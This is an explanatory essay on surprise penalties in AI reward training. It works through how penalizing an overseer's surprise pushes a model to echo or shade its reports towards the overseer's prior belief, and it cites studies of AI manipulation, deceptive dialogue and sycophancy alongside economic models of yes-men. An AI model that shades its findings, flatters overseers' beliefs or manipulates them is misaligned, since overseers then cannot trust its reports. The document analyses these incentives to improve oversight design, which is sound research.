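# Surprise penalties in AI training and the incentive to echo the overseer's beliefs

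## What is a surprise penalty, and what is it meant to catch?

A surprise penalty reduces the reward an AI model receives during training, and the reduction is larger the more the model's conclusion surprises whoever judges it. It is one proposed guard against manipulation. A model that manipulates people will usually leave them believing something they did not believe before, so a designer who wants less manipulation might penalize the model for changing minds.

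Developers first train language models to predict text, then train them further with rewards. The model writes an answer, a grader gives it a numerical score (the reward), and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Over many rounds, this shapes the model's policy, which is its rule for choosing answers, expressed as a probability for each possible answer. The grader can be a human rater, a reward model (a separate network that imitates human ratings) or an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's answers). The overseer is the person or model whose judgement of the output sets the reward.

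Training of this kind responds strongly to penalties. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one on words such as "wait" and "hmm", which language models tend to write when they reason aloud. The developers shrank the reward for correct answers as the count of such words rose. Near the end of training the average maths answer contained 0.6 of them, against 7.3 in a run without the penalty. A surprise penalty would be the same sort of instrument, aimed at the overseer's reaction. In its simplest form:

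reward = quality score − λ × surprise

Here λ (lambda) is a number the designer picks, and it sets the price of surprising the overseer.

Suppose a model reviews the trial data on a common drug and becomes 95% sure of claim C, that the drug does not work. The overseer has not read the trials and gives C a probability of 10%. This is the overseer's prior, the probability they give a claim before reading the AI's answer. If the model reports what it found, it will surprise the overseer and lose reward, even if C is true. But the penalty exists to catch a model that pushes C for some other reason, and an overseer who cannot check the trials has no direct way to tell the two models apart.

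### Why measure belief

Manipulation is hard to detect from outside. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) break it into incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and find problems in observing each. An investigator trying to establish intent would want the model's own forecast of what its words will do, but any such forecast in a language model is implicit and hard to extract. An investigator could test for covertness by asking people whether they noticed the influence, but people misjudge how these systems work, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. Carroll and colleagues also warn that training on human feedback can reward manipulation even if no designer wants it, because a manipulative answer can win approval or clicks. One remedy they mention is changing the objective to penalise influence heavily.

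Another approach is to look for manipulative tactics in the text. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies by a Google DeepMind team, with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India. Some participants discussed a question of public policy, finance or health with a model that had a covert goal, while a control group read information cards. The researchers counted the manipulative cues in the model's messages and asked participants to rate their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict how well the manipulation worked. A grader that counted tactics could therefore fail conversations that had no effect on people's beliefs and pass others that had changed them a good deal.

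To measure a change in belief, the overseer states a probability for C before and after reading the review. Nobody has to know what the model intended, or even whether C is true, which is a large part of the appeal for questions the overseer cannot check. But good evidence changes beliefs too, and a before-and-after rating cannot separate its effect from that of manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish manipulation, which bypasses a person's reasoning, from rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons for the person to weigh. They call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because both kinds of influence may have contributed to the change.

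### Surprisal and belief shift

A designer can choose from many formulas for surprise. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) analyses 18 of them and draws on a distinction from neuroscience between "puzzlement" surprise, or how odd an observation seems, and "enlightenment" surprise, or how much the observation changes one's beliefs. Two measures matter for a surprise penalty, one of each kind.

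Surprisal is the puzzlement measure. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the overseer gave to what the AI then said. If q is the overseer's prior for the claim:

surprisal = −ln q

The surprisal of C is −ln 0.10, or about 2.30. For the opposite claim, that the drug works, it is −ln 0.90, or about 0.11. The penalty for asserting C is therefore about 22 times as large. *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences* (Anikin, 2026) uses base-2 logarithms, which changes only the unit. Surprisal depends only on the prior and the conclusion, so the reasons the model gives for C don't affect it.

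Belief shift is the distance between the overseer's belief before and after reading the answer. The usual way to compute it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If the overseer's probability for C moves from q to q′:

belief shift = q′ ln(q′ / q) + (1 − q′) ln((1 − q′) / (1 − q))

An overseer who stays at 10% has a belief shift of zero, although the surprisal of C is still 2.30. One who becomes certain of C has a belief shift of 2.30, equal to the surprisal. Most cases fall between these two. Suppose the overseer thinks the model is an honest source that is right 95% of the time. Such a source would assert C in 14% of cases (0.10 × 0.95 when C is true, plus 0.90 × 0.05 when it is false). By Bayes' theorem, the overseer should then move to 0.095 / 0.14, or about 68%, which gives a belief shift of 0.97.

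An exact equation relates the two measures if surprisal is calculated for hearing the message rather than for the claim itself. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* shows that the surprisal of an observation equals the belief shift plus the uncertainty that remains. Hearing C had a probability of 14%, so its surprisal is 1.97. Of this, 0.97 is belief shift, and the other 1.00 reflects the overseer's lingering doubt, since the source may have made a mistake. A penalty on surprisal includes both parts, while a penalty on belief shift includes only the part where the overseer was convinced.

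Researchers can already compute belief shift for language models, which matters if the overseer is one. In *AutoDiscovery*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) ask a model many times whether a hypothesis is true, show it the result of an experiment, and ask again. They turn the two counts of "true" into probability distributions and take the KL divergence between them. The same method would measure an LLM judge's belief in C. However, their system rewards surprise rather than penalizing it. It searches scientific datasets for hypotheses worth testing, and a hypothesis earns reward when the result moves the model's belief across 50%. Over 21 datasets, it found 5–29% more hypotheses that surprised the model than rival search methods did, and about two-thirds of its surprising discoveries also surprised human experts. A follow-up, *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*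 (2026), criticizes the original for measuring surprise against fixed beliefs, and updates the prior with earlier findings before scoring the next one.

Neither formula quite matches what people mean by "surprising". Suppose the review mentions that the trials enrolled 4,217 patients. The overseer might have given that exact number a chance of one in 5,000, which makes its surprisal about 8.5, far above that of C, but nobody would be surprised to read it. Itti and Baldi (2009), in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, address this by counting data as surprising only if they substantially change the observer's beliefs, however improbable the data are. Their example, which *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* retells, is television static. The first burst is surprising. Every later frame is a new and very improbable pattern of dots, but the viewer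 already believes that the set is showing static and learns nothing more.

Baras and Na'aman argue in *What Makes Something Surprising?* that a fact surprises someone to the extent that it is both unexpected and significant to that person. C is significant to anyone who prescribes the drug, but the enrolment figure hardly is. A designer would therefore have to decide which of the model's statements count as conclusions before applying any penalty. Otherwise, the model would be penalized most for giving exact figures.

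Baras and Na'aman also separate what surprises a person from what merits surprise. They hold that surprise is out of place when the person ought to have expected the fact. On that view, if the overseer had the trials on hand and they plainly showed that the drug fails, being surprised at C would be the overseer's failing. A surprise penalty would still count against the model, because it depends only on the overseer's actual prior.

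### When surprise is evidence of manipulation

Bayes' theorem alone still supports a reasonable argument for suspicion. Suppose 90% of sources are honest and an honest source is right 95% of the time. (This general accuracy rate is separate from the model's 95% confidence in C.) The other 10% are manipulators who always assert C.

Suppose an overseer receives 10,000 reports on claims like C, and one in ten of these claims is true, matching the overseer's prior. Manipulators write 1,000 reports, all asserting the claim. Honest sources write the other 9,000. The claim is true in 900 of these cases, and 855 reports correctly assert it. It is false in the other 8,100, and 405 reports assert it by mistake. In total, 2,260 reports assert the claim, and 1,000 of them come from manipulators, so hearing C raises the probability of manipulation from 10% to about 44%.

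The less the overseer expected C, the more hearing it raises the probability of manipulation, as a supporter of the penalty would hope. If the overseer had given C even odds, that probability would have risen to only 18%. If the overseer had given C a 1% chance, it would have risen to 65%. Fewer honest sources assert an unexpected claim, so manipulators make up a larger share of those who do. The 405 honest mistakes also make a surprising answer count against a source's competence, but that is a separate inference. The overseer still should not dismiss the claim, because it is true in 955 of the 2,260 reports, so belief in C should rise from 10% to 42%.

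All of this assumes that manipulators want to assert C, as a rival manufacturer might. The company that makes the drug would want the overseer to go on believing that it works, so its manipulators would say what the overseer expects to hear. If all the manipulators are of that sort, only the 1,260 honest reports assert C. The overseer can then be sure that a source asserting C is not a manipulator, and should believe C with a probability of 68%. A report that the drug works raises the probability of manipulation only slightly, from 10% to about 11%.

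Between these extremes, everything turns on a comparison of two rates. Write m for the share of manipulators who would assert C, and h for the share of honest sources who would, which is 14% here. Then:

odds of manipulation after hearing C = odds before × m / h

Hearing C is a reason for suspicion if manipulators assert it more than 14% of the time, and a reason for trust if they assert it less often. The overseer's own surprise determines h but not m. To estimate m, the overseer needs some idea of who might be manipulating and what they would gain. Applying a blanket surprise penalty skips this step and amounts to assuming that every manipulator wants to say something unexpected. That assumption is reasonable for a fraudster selling a novel scheme, but not for a flatterer, who tells the overseer what the overseer already believes.

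### What researchers have proposed and tried

The closest developed proposal comes from recommender systems, the software that picks items for a user's feed. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) worry that a system trained for long-term engagement has an incentive to shift users' tastes towards whatever is easiest to satisfy. Their reward adds up three scores for each item the user picks, which measure how engaging the item is under the user's current preferences, under their initial preferences, and under the preferences they would have formed from random recommendations. An item that appeals to the user only because the system has changed their tastes scores low on the last two.

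Carroll and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated users, in a setting designed to reward manipulation. Without the penalty terms, the system trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on current engagement and −0.08 when judged by users' initial preferences. With them, it scored 5.28 and 6.21. The penalty reduced engagement somewhat but kept users' preferences much closer to where they had started. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that how real people would respond is an open question.

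They also did not want to use initial preferences as the only standard, because that would produce a system that works to keep people as they are. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues repeat the objection for beliefs, since people change without being manipulated and a news recommender helps its readers by updating their beliefs. A surprise penalty uses the baseline they distrust, because it measures every conclusion against what the overseer believed at the start. In the drug case, a better baseline in principle is what the overseer would believe after reading the trials unaided, but an overseer with time to do that would have little need for the model.

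More recently, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) argued in *The Hidden Puppet Master* that safety work should move from detecting manipulative tactics to auditing "belief impact". They had 1,035 people each choose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rate a related statement from 0 to 100. Each person then chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for five to ten turns and rated the statement again. In some conversations, the model had a hidden incentive, either harmful or benign. When the researchers ran detectors from earlier work on the transcripts, the tactics flagged did not correlate with how much people's beliefs changed. Only an overall rating of persuasiveness did, and weakly, with a correlation of 0.137, where 1 would be a perfect match. Language models that predicted the second rating from the transcript and the first rating did better, with correlations between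 0.38 and 0.46, but their predictions were still off by 14 to 17 points on average.

These results support measuring belief, at least over the few minutes that the study covered. They give less support to penalising shifts in belief. An auditor who finds a large shift can go back to the conversation and check whether the evidence justified it, whereas a penalty in the reward applies whether or not it did.

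Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a language model on an explicit surprise penalty, though graders may already mark down unexpected answers without being told to. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. In one task, a language model plays a seller who wants a buyer to view a house, and a second model plays the buyer. After each message, another model call estimates what the buyer now believes about five features of the house, such as whether it has a garage. The researchers trained the seller, a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with a penalty for moving the buyer's beliefs away from the truth. It scored 0.11 for misleading the buyer, against 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version of the same model, but its success at the task fell from 0.53 to 0.40. The researchers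 could compute this penalty because they had written the facts about the house themselves, whereas nobody has a list of correct answers for the drug.

For comparison, they also computed plain belief shift, which ignores whether the beliefs are true, and called it "deceptive regret". On 60 dialogues that human annotators rated for deception, it correlated with their ratings at 0.74, compared with 0.79 for the truth-based measure and 0.58 to 0.67 for three measures based on the text of each message. Where speakers often have a reason to mislead, a big change in the listener's beliefs is a fair sign of deception.

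In one dialogue, a penalty on belief shift would have given an honest seller close to the full penalty. The buyer began by believing that the house had all five features, when it had three. The seller truthfully said that there was no garage and no basement, and by the end the buyer was right about all five features. The belief-shift score was 2, on a measure that generally runs from 0 to 2.5 in that task.

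## Which answers earn the most reward under a surprise penalty?

Further training under such a penalty would push the honest seller to lose less reward. What it would learn depends on the form its answers take. A model that has to pick one answer can pick the one the overseer already believes, while a model that reports a probability can move the number towards the overseer's. A little algebra gives the best response in each case, provided the model has to answer, and in a single message. (A model that could stay silent, or spread the news over several messages, would have other ways to reduce the penalty.)

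### Choosing an answer

In the drug example, the model can assert C, that the drug does not work, or it can say that the drug works. Let r(y) be the quality score of answer y, and p(y) the overseer's prior for it (for C, the quantity written q earlier). Subtracting λ times the surprisal, −ln p(y), gives:

reward(y) = r(y) + λ ln p(y)

If the grader cannot tell which answer is true, it gives both the same quality score, and their rewards differ only because of the penalty. With the surprisals worked out earlier, "the drug works" earns about 2.20λ more than C, whatever the trials found. A grader who can check the answer might give 1 for the truth and 0 for a falsehood. If C is true, it then earns more only when λ is below about 0.46. Above that, "the drug works" earns more even though the grader knows it is false.

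Training usually stops short of the highest-reward answer, because developers add a second penalty for moving far from the base policy, the one the model had when this stage of training began. They measure the distance by KL divergence and weight it by 1/β, so a larger β lets the reward move the policy further. Training then tries to maximize:

average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ base policy)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this problem for a general reward by ordinary calculus. Write π(y) for the policy's probability of answer y and π₀(y) for the base policy's. Differentiating with respect to π(y), with a constant to keep the probabilities adding up to 1, gives:

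r(y) + λ ln p(y) − (1/β) × (ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1) + constant = 0

Multiplying by β and solving for ln π(y) gives:

ln π(y) = ln π₀(y) + β r(y) + βλ ln p(y) + constant

Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product (∝ means "is proportional to"):

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(β r(y)) × p(y)^(βλ)

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives the general form of the optimal policy without calculus. Any other policy falls short of the maximum by exactly 1/β times its KL divergence from the optimal one. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when two distributions are identical, so no other policy does as well.

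The last factor comes from the surprise penalty, which multiplies each answer's probability by the overseer's prior raised to the power βλ. This power grows with both the size of the penalty and the pressure of training. Suppose the base policy asserts C 95% of the time, matching the model's confidence. Its odds for C are 19 to 1, and the overseer's are 1 to 9. With equal quality scores, the trained model's odds of asserting C are 19 × (1/9)^(βλ). The table shows these odds as percentages, and does the same for a base policy that asserts C 99.9% of the time.

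| βλ | Asserts C, from a base of 95% | Asserts C, from a base of 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 68% | 99.1% |
| 2 | 19% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 58% |

At βλ = 2, a model that initially answered C 95% of the time answers "the drug works" about 80% of the time. At βλ = 3, it does so almost every time. This is close to echoing, which means giving an answer because the overseer already believes it, regardless of the evidence.

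The second column falls more slowly. A proof in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows why. When answers fall into two groups, the change in each group's share has as a factor the product of the base policy's probabilities for the two groups. That product is 0.0475 when the base policy gives one group 95%, and about 0.001 when it gives one group 99.9%. Under a moderate penalty, a conclusion the model almost never departs from is therefore fairly safe, while one that the evidence supports strongly but not overwhelmingly is much more exposed.

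The formula describes an ideal end point. Shapira and colleagues note that the usual algorithms only approximate it, and only when they run close to convergence. Some developers also leave out the KL term, as Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) did in *Beyond Binary Rewards* when they trained models to state their confidence. Without that term, nothing in the objective keeps the policy near its starting point, so if the grader scores both answers equally, the best policy is to say every time that the drug works, however small λ is.

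Developers can also use a reward without further training, by sampling several answers and keeping the one that scores highest. If both answers are equally good, "the drug works" is kept whenever it appears among the samples, so C is kept only if every sample asserts it. If each sample has a 95% chance of asserting C, they all do so 81% of the time with four samples, 44% with 16 and 0.6% with 100. The size of λ makes no difference here either, since any positive penalty breaks the tie.

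Human ratings already seem to contain a similar term. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, modelled a rater's reward as the true quality of an answer plus α times its log-probability under a base language model. Using 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked equally correct, they estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. By the same algebra as above, training on such ratings raises the base model's probabilities to a power greater than 1, which favours typical answers. *Verbalized Sampling* describes this as a tie-breaker between answers of equal quality. However, the term measures how typical the text is, not how strongly the rater believes the claim. It also strengthens preferences the base model already has, whereas the overseer's prior can oppose them, as it does for C.

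### Reporting a probability

A model that can answer "95% likely" has a less drastic option than switching sides. Suppose a grader later learns whether C is true and charges the model the squared difference between its report and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0. This is the Brier score. Write m for the model's belief in C (no longer the share of manipulators, as earlier) and s for its report. The expected charge is:

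(s − m)² + m(1 − m)

The model cannot change the second part, so its best report is s = m. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper".

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a reward for correct answers minus a Brier penalty on its stated confidence. On questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a version rewarded only for correctness. Accuracy was similar, at 62.1% with the penalty and 63.0% without it.

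Now add a surprise penalty of λ(s − p)², where p is the overseer's prior for C. This measures the belief shift of an overseer who accepts the report at face value, using squared distance in place of KL divergence. The model's expected charge becomes:

(s − m)² + λ(s − p)² + m(1 − m)

The derivative with respect to s is 2(s − m) + 2λ(s − p). Setting it to zero gives the best report:

s = (m + λp) / (1 + λ)

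This is a weighted average of the two beliefs, with weight 1 on the model's and λ on the overseer's. Moving a report part of the way towards the overseer's prior is called shading. In the drug case, the best report is 87% at λ = 0.1, 67% at λ = 0.5, 52.5% at λ = 1 and 38% at λ = 2. A different formula for surprise changes the numbers, but the best report still moves towards the overseer's prior. With a logarithmic accuracy score and the KL version of belief shift, for example, the best report at λ = 1 is about 45%.

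These reports depend on someone eventually scoring the outcome. If nobody does, only the penalty remains and the best report is p, so the model would say 10% whatever it had read, for any λ above zero. If graders score a share w of the outcomes, and the model cannot tell which, the best report is (wm + λp) / (w + λ). With one outcome in ten scored and λ = 1, the best report is 18%. This is a problem for the penalty's supporters, because much of its appeal was for questions the overseer cannot check, where w is close to zero.

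A surprise penalty cannot discourage surprising reports and still leave the honest report earning the most reward. This follows from a result that Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They describe a reward scheme by two curves, which give the reward at each stated confidence c when the answer is right and when it is wrong. For the honest report to be best, the slope of the first curve divided by c − 1 must equal the slope of the second divided by c. A surprise penalty lowers both curves by the same amount at each c, because the overseer's surprise at the report comes before anyone knows whether the answer is right. If the honest report was best before the penalty, it stays best only if the penalty's slope gives the same result when divided by c − 1 and by c, which requires a slope of zero.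 The penalty would then be the same for every report and would not discourage surprise.

### What an overseer can recover

Shading misstates the model's belief without necessarily destroying the information. An overseer who knows λ and p can rearrange the formula:

m = (1 + λ)s − λp

For a report of 52.5% at λ = 1, this gives 2 × 0.525 − 0.10, or 95%.

Economists have studied the same kind of decoding in people. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) models a sender, such as a financial analyst, who wants investors to think well of a stock. Either the analyst is penalized for lying or some investors believe whatever they read. In the paper's equilibria, the analyst exaggerates predictably and sends a different message for each true value, so sophisticated investors can work out the true value while credulous ones are deceived. An overseer who takes the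 52.5% literally makes the same mistake as the credulous investors, except that the error is towards what the overseer already believed.

Decoding also requires the right λ. A reader who thinks it is 0.5 will turn the 52.5% into 74%. Economic models of reporting suggest that this sort of doubt makes reports less informative. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ both in how they would naturally act and in how easily they can game a signal. As the incentive to game grows, their actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about the natural behaviour observers want to learn about. Nguyen (2015) summarizes a related model of company earnings, in which investors cannot fully correct for bias in a manager's reports if they do not know how much the manager gains from a higher share price. The less they know, the less information the reports carry.

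People who use a model after training are in a similar position, because its answers have the prior of the overseers who trained it built into them. If half of those overseers gave C a probability of 10% and half gave it 50%, the model earns the most reward by shading its answer towards their average of 30%, and at λ = 1 it reports 62.5%. A user who decoded that report using a prior of 10% would get 115%, which is impossible, so they would at least know that something was wrong.

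Decoding can also make the shading worse. Suppose the penalty uses the overseer's actual belief after reading, and the overseer has learned to correct for shading. The correction restores the surprise, so the model gains by shading further. To follow this through, say that the model's report covers a fraction k of the distance from p to m, and that the overseer divides by k to recover m. The model's best reply is then to cover a new fraction:

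new k = k² / (k² + λ)

At λ = 1, the best report is 52.5% while the overseer takes reports literally (k = 1). It falls to 27% once the overseer learns to correct for that, and to about 13% after the next correction. Further corrections bring it down to the overseer's prior. The report settles before reaching the prior only if k(1 − k) = λ has a solution, which requires λ to be no more than 0.25. At λ = 0.2, for example, it settles at about 72%, which the overseer can still decode.

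An overseer cannot recover a model's belief from its answer when different beliefs lead to the same answer. Suppose a developer sets the trained model to give only its most likely answer. By the product formula at βλ = 2, C is the most likely answer only if the base policy favoured it by more than 81 to 1, which is a probability of about 98.8%. A model that started at 95% on C and one that started at 5% will therefore both say that the drug works, and even an overseer who knows λ exactly cannot tell them apart by their answers.

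Probability reports can lose information in the same way. If the model has to round to the nearest ten points, then at λ = 1 it reports 50% for every belief between 80% and 100%. The loss also depends on the shape of the penalty. If the penalty is on plain distance from the prior instead of squared distance, then at λ = 1 the model reports exactly 10% for every belief up to 60%.

A hard limit does the most harm to the strongest findings. If a designer effectively forbids reports more than 30 points from the prior, a model that is 45% sure of C and one that is 99% sure will both report 40%. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) finds a similar pattern among senders who want to seem better than they are on a scale with a fixed top. Senders low on the scale exaggerate by different amounts, so a listener can still tell them apart. Those near the top run out of room to exaggerate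 and send the same messages, however strong the disincentive to lie.

### Counting the prior twice

Most readers will take a report at face value and weigh it against what they already think. This is sensible if the report is honest, but a mistake if it has already been shifted toward their beliefs.

Suppose the model began with no leaning either way, so that its 95% reflects evidence of 19 to 1 from the trials, and that the overseer's 10% rests on separate evidence. If the model reports 95% honestly, the overseer multiplies its own odds by 19 and again arrives at 68%. If the model reports the shaded 52.5%, the overseer takes this as evidence of only 1.1 to 1 and arrives at 11%, close to the original 10%. The overseer's prior has then been counted twice, once when the model shaded its report and again when the overseer weighed that report.

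The same thing can happen with a model that picks answers. At βλ = 1, an overseer who asks the question many times will get C in 68% of the replies, or odds of 2.1 to 1. Those odds equal 19 × 1/9, so they already include the factor of 1/9. An overseer who treats them as fresh evidence multiplies by 1/9 again and ends up giving C a probability of 19%, the figure in the table for a penalty twice as strong.

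There is some evidence that experts fail to allow for such overlap. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which giving professional radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of their own information. The study does not directly test double counting of this kind, because nobody had shaded the predictions towards the radiologists' views. But a surprise penalty would increase the overlap that readers might fail to allow for.

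### When a pull towards the prior helps

The overseer's prior can also contain useful information. Suppose the 10% comes from a careful reading of patient records that the model has never seen. The combined evidence supports 68%, so the model's 95% is too high, and a report shifted towards 10% will be more accurate. At λ = 0.47, the report that earns the most reward is exactly 68%, and any positive λ up to about 1.77 gives a report closer to 68% than the honest report of 95%. If the model picks answers instead, βλ = 1 makes it assert C exactly as often as the combined evidence warrants. In the radiology study, contextual information about the patient did improve radiologists' performance, which gives this case some support.

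Now suppose the overseer's 10% comes from an old review article, and the model has read that article, the trials it covered and several later ones. The overseer has no information the model lacks, so 95% is the best available estimate and any shading toward 10% makes the report less accurate. The expected Brier score, which measures inaccuracy, rises nearly fivefold, from 0.0475 for the honest report to 0.228 for the shaded report at λ = 1.

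The penalty is the same in both cases. To set λ well, a designer would need to know, for each question, how much the overseers have seen that the model has not.

Even with the patient records, the benefit depends on who reads the answer. An overseer who knows the records can combine them with an honest report of 95% and reach 68%. If the model reports 68% instead, an overseer who combines that with the records ends up at 19%. The shaded report helps someone who takes it as it stands, such as a patient without access to the records. Giving the model the records would also help that patient, because its honest report would then be 68% even without a penalty.

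## Why do human advisers lean towards what their judges already believe?

Employers faced a version of this problem long before AI developers did. A supervisor who has no time to study a question asks an analyst to do it, then has to judge the analyst's report. Often the supervisor can only compare the report with their own opinion. Economists have modelled this situation for employees who want a bonus and for newspapers that want a reputation for accuracy. In both models, the judge wants the truth but gets reports that lean towards what the judge already believed.

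### Pay that depends on the boss's opinion

Prendergast (1993) showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* that workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion when a firm evaluates their performance subjectively. The incentive arises because the firm has to give workers a reason to make an effort, so it can exist even if the supervisor doesn't enjoy flattery.

*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, sets out the basic model. A boss needs to estimate some number. A worker can study the question, and studying harder reduces the error in their findings. The boss also has a rough estimate. If no better information will ever arrive, the boss can only compare the worker's report with that estimate, or with reports from other employees, and pay more for a closer match.

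This rule works well until the worker gets a hint of what the boss thinks. Without a hint, the worker's best guess at the boss's estimate is their own honest finding, because the boss's estimate is noisy but centred on the truth. Careful study brings the report closer to the truth, and therefore closer on average to the boss's estimate.

Suppose a supervisor wants to know how many points a drug takes off patients' blood pressure. A worker reads the trials and estimates 2 points, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 2. The supervisor has their own estimate, with a typical error of 4. From a remark in a meeting, the worker gathers that the supervisor's estimate is about 8, give or take 2. The worker is paid less the larger the squared gap between the worker's report and the supervisor's estimate.

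To earn the most, the worker has to forecast the supervisor's estimate. The trial finding predicts it with a squared error of 20, because the finding can miss the truth (4) and so can the supervisor (16). The hint predicts it with a squared error of only 4. The best forecast weights each in inverse proportion to its squared error, which gives the finding 1/6 and the hint 5/6:

best report = (1/6) × 2 + (5/6) × 8 = 7

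A worker who cared only about judging the drug accurately would report 3, because the supervisor's opinion is also some evidence about the drug. The other four points come from the pay rule.

The supervisor cannot reliably undo this, because they know their own estimate but not what the worker took it to be. In the earlier decoding example, the overseer knew exactly which prior the model had shaded towards. To reverse the formula here, the supervisor must multiply the report by 6 and subtract 5 times their own estimate, which also multiplies any misreading of the hint by 5. The recovered finding is typically off by about 10 points, compared with 2 for an honestly reported finding and 4 for the supervisor's own estimate.

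The rule also rewards learning the boss's opinion more than studying the evidence. A worker who repeats the hint without reading the trials has an expected squared gap of 4, and reading them lowers it only to 3.3. A small improvement in the hint is worth 25 times as much to the worker as an equal improvement in the finding. Overcoming Bias says more generally that the scheme can richly reward efforts to learn the boss's opinion, even though those efforts are a waste to a boss who wants a good estimate.

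Most people are somewhat reluctant to misreport. Suppose the worker's discomfort grows with the squared distance between the report and the honest answer of 3. The worker's best report is then an average of 7 and 3, with 7 weighted by the strength of the bonus and 3 by the strength of the reluctance. If the two are equally strong, the best report is 5. It is 4 if the bonus is a third as strong as the reluctance, and 6 if the bonus is three times as strong. This is the shading formula with the bonus in place of λ.

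With no bonus, the worker reports honestly but has no financial reason to read the trials. If the firm uses this bonus to get more effort, it therefore also gets more conformity. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do best to give up incentive contracts and keep its workers honest, and that the desire to conform is likely to make decisions more centralized. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, predict weaker performance pay for a related reason. Firms weaken it to limit the damage from supervisors who reward their favourites, partly because monitoring supervisors' decisions directly can create yes men.

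### Disputes over the yes-men model

*"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) shows that under optimally designed contracts, which it calls integrity contracts, a worker both works hard and reports honestly, so the firm doesn't have to choose between effort and honesty.

Under such a contract, the supervisor in the blood-pressure example might ask for the finding and the hint separately, combine them with the formula above, and pay according to how well the result predicts the supervisor's estimate. Reporting 2 and 8 truthfully produces 7, the best available forecast, so the worker gains nothing by lying about the trials. Other pairs that combine to 7 pay the same, however, so the worker has no positive reason to be truthful either. A larger bonus can then restore the incentive to read the trials, but if the worker can also spend time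 studying the supervisor, it increases the reward for that too.

The Overcoming Bias post objects that real bosses behave differently from the one in the model. A boss who wanted independent effort would hide their opinion until the report was in and discourage employees from comparing notes. But bosses with yes men usually make their views plain. The post suggests that they are showing dominance, or that their own bosses judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. If so, much of the conformity in real organizations has little to do with the difficulty of rewarding effort.

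A more ordinary reason for a manager to share an opinion is that it saves the worker from rediscovering what the manager already knows. De Bettignies and Zabojnik (2013), in *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations*, weigh this benefit against the loss of effort. In their model, the worker benefits only if the manager's final estimate is close to the truth, so the worker has no reason to flatter the manager. Even so, sharing can weaken effort, because the worker's findings matter less once the manager has shared theirs. The manager may therefore falsely claim to know nothing. Workers anticipate this and hold back some effort even when the claim is true.

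Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of 'Yes Men'*, argues that the market corrects the problem because firms that rely on yes men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, while governments face no such discipline. This works only if mistakes cause losses that can be traced to bad advice, but Prendergast's model is about questions on which nothing better than the boss's estimate ever becomes available. In *Yes Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins find that competition inside a firm can instead make the problem worse. In their model, employees compete for a prize by making investment decisions, and the contest itself can push them to agree too much with preconceived notions.

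There is little direct evidence for the yes-men model. *The Provision of Incentives in Firms* (Prendergast, 1999) surveyed research on performance pay and found considerable evidence that people respond to it, but less evidence that firms design contracts as the theory predicts. It also concluded that economists knew little about how firms motivate workers whose output is hard to measure, the kind of workers the model describes.

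### Judging a source by its conclusions

The same lean can appear without a pay rule. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, model a news outlet whose readers want only the truth. The readers cannot observe the outlet's quality directly, so they infer it from its reports.

Take a source that is equally likely to be always right or to guess by flipping a coin. A reader gives claim C, that the drug does not work, a probability of 10%. The reader expects an always-right source to assert C 10% of the time and a guesser to assert it 50% of the time. By Bayes' theorem:

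chance of a good source after hearing C = (0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.50) = 17%

If the source denies C, the same calculation gives 0.45 / 0.70, or 64%. The reader started at 50% and reasoned correctly in both cases. Poor sources contradict a well-founded belief more often than good ones do, so contradiction is evidence that a source is less competent. Unlike the earlier calculation about manipulators, this one requires no assumption about what anybody wants the reader to believe. But the reader's confidence in a source that asserts C falls just as much when the source is always right as when it is guessing.

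Surveys show the pattern this predicts. In 2002, nearly 30% of self-described American conservatives said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported, compared with less than 15% of liberals. Less than 20% of conservatives and more than 35% of liberals said the same of National Public Radio. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that readers who started from different beliefs would rate the outlets differently even without the taste for agreeable news that many people would use to explain the gap.

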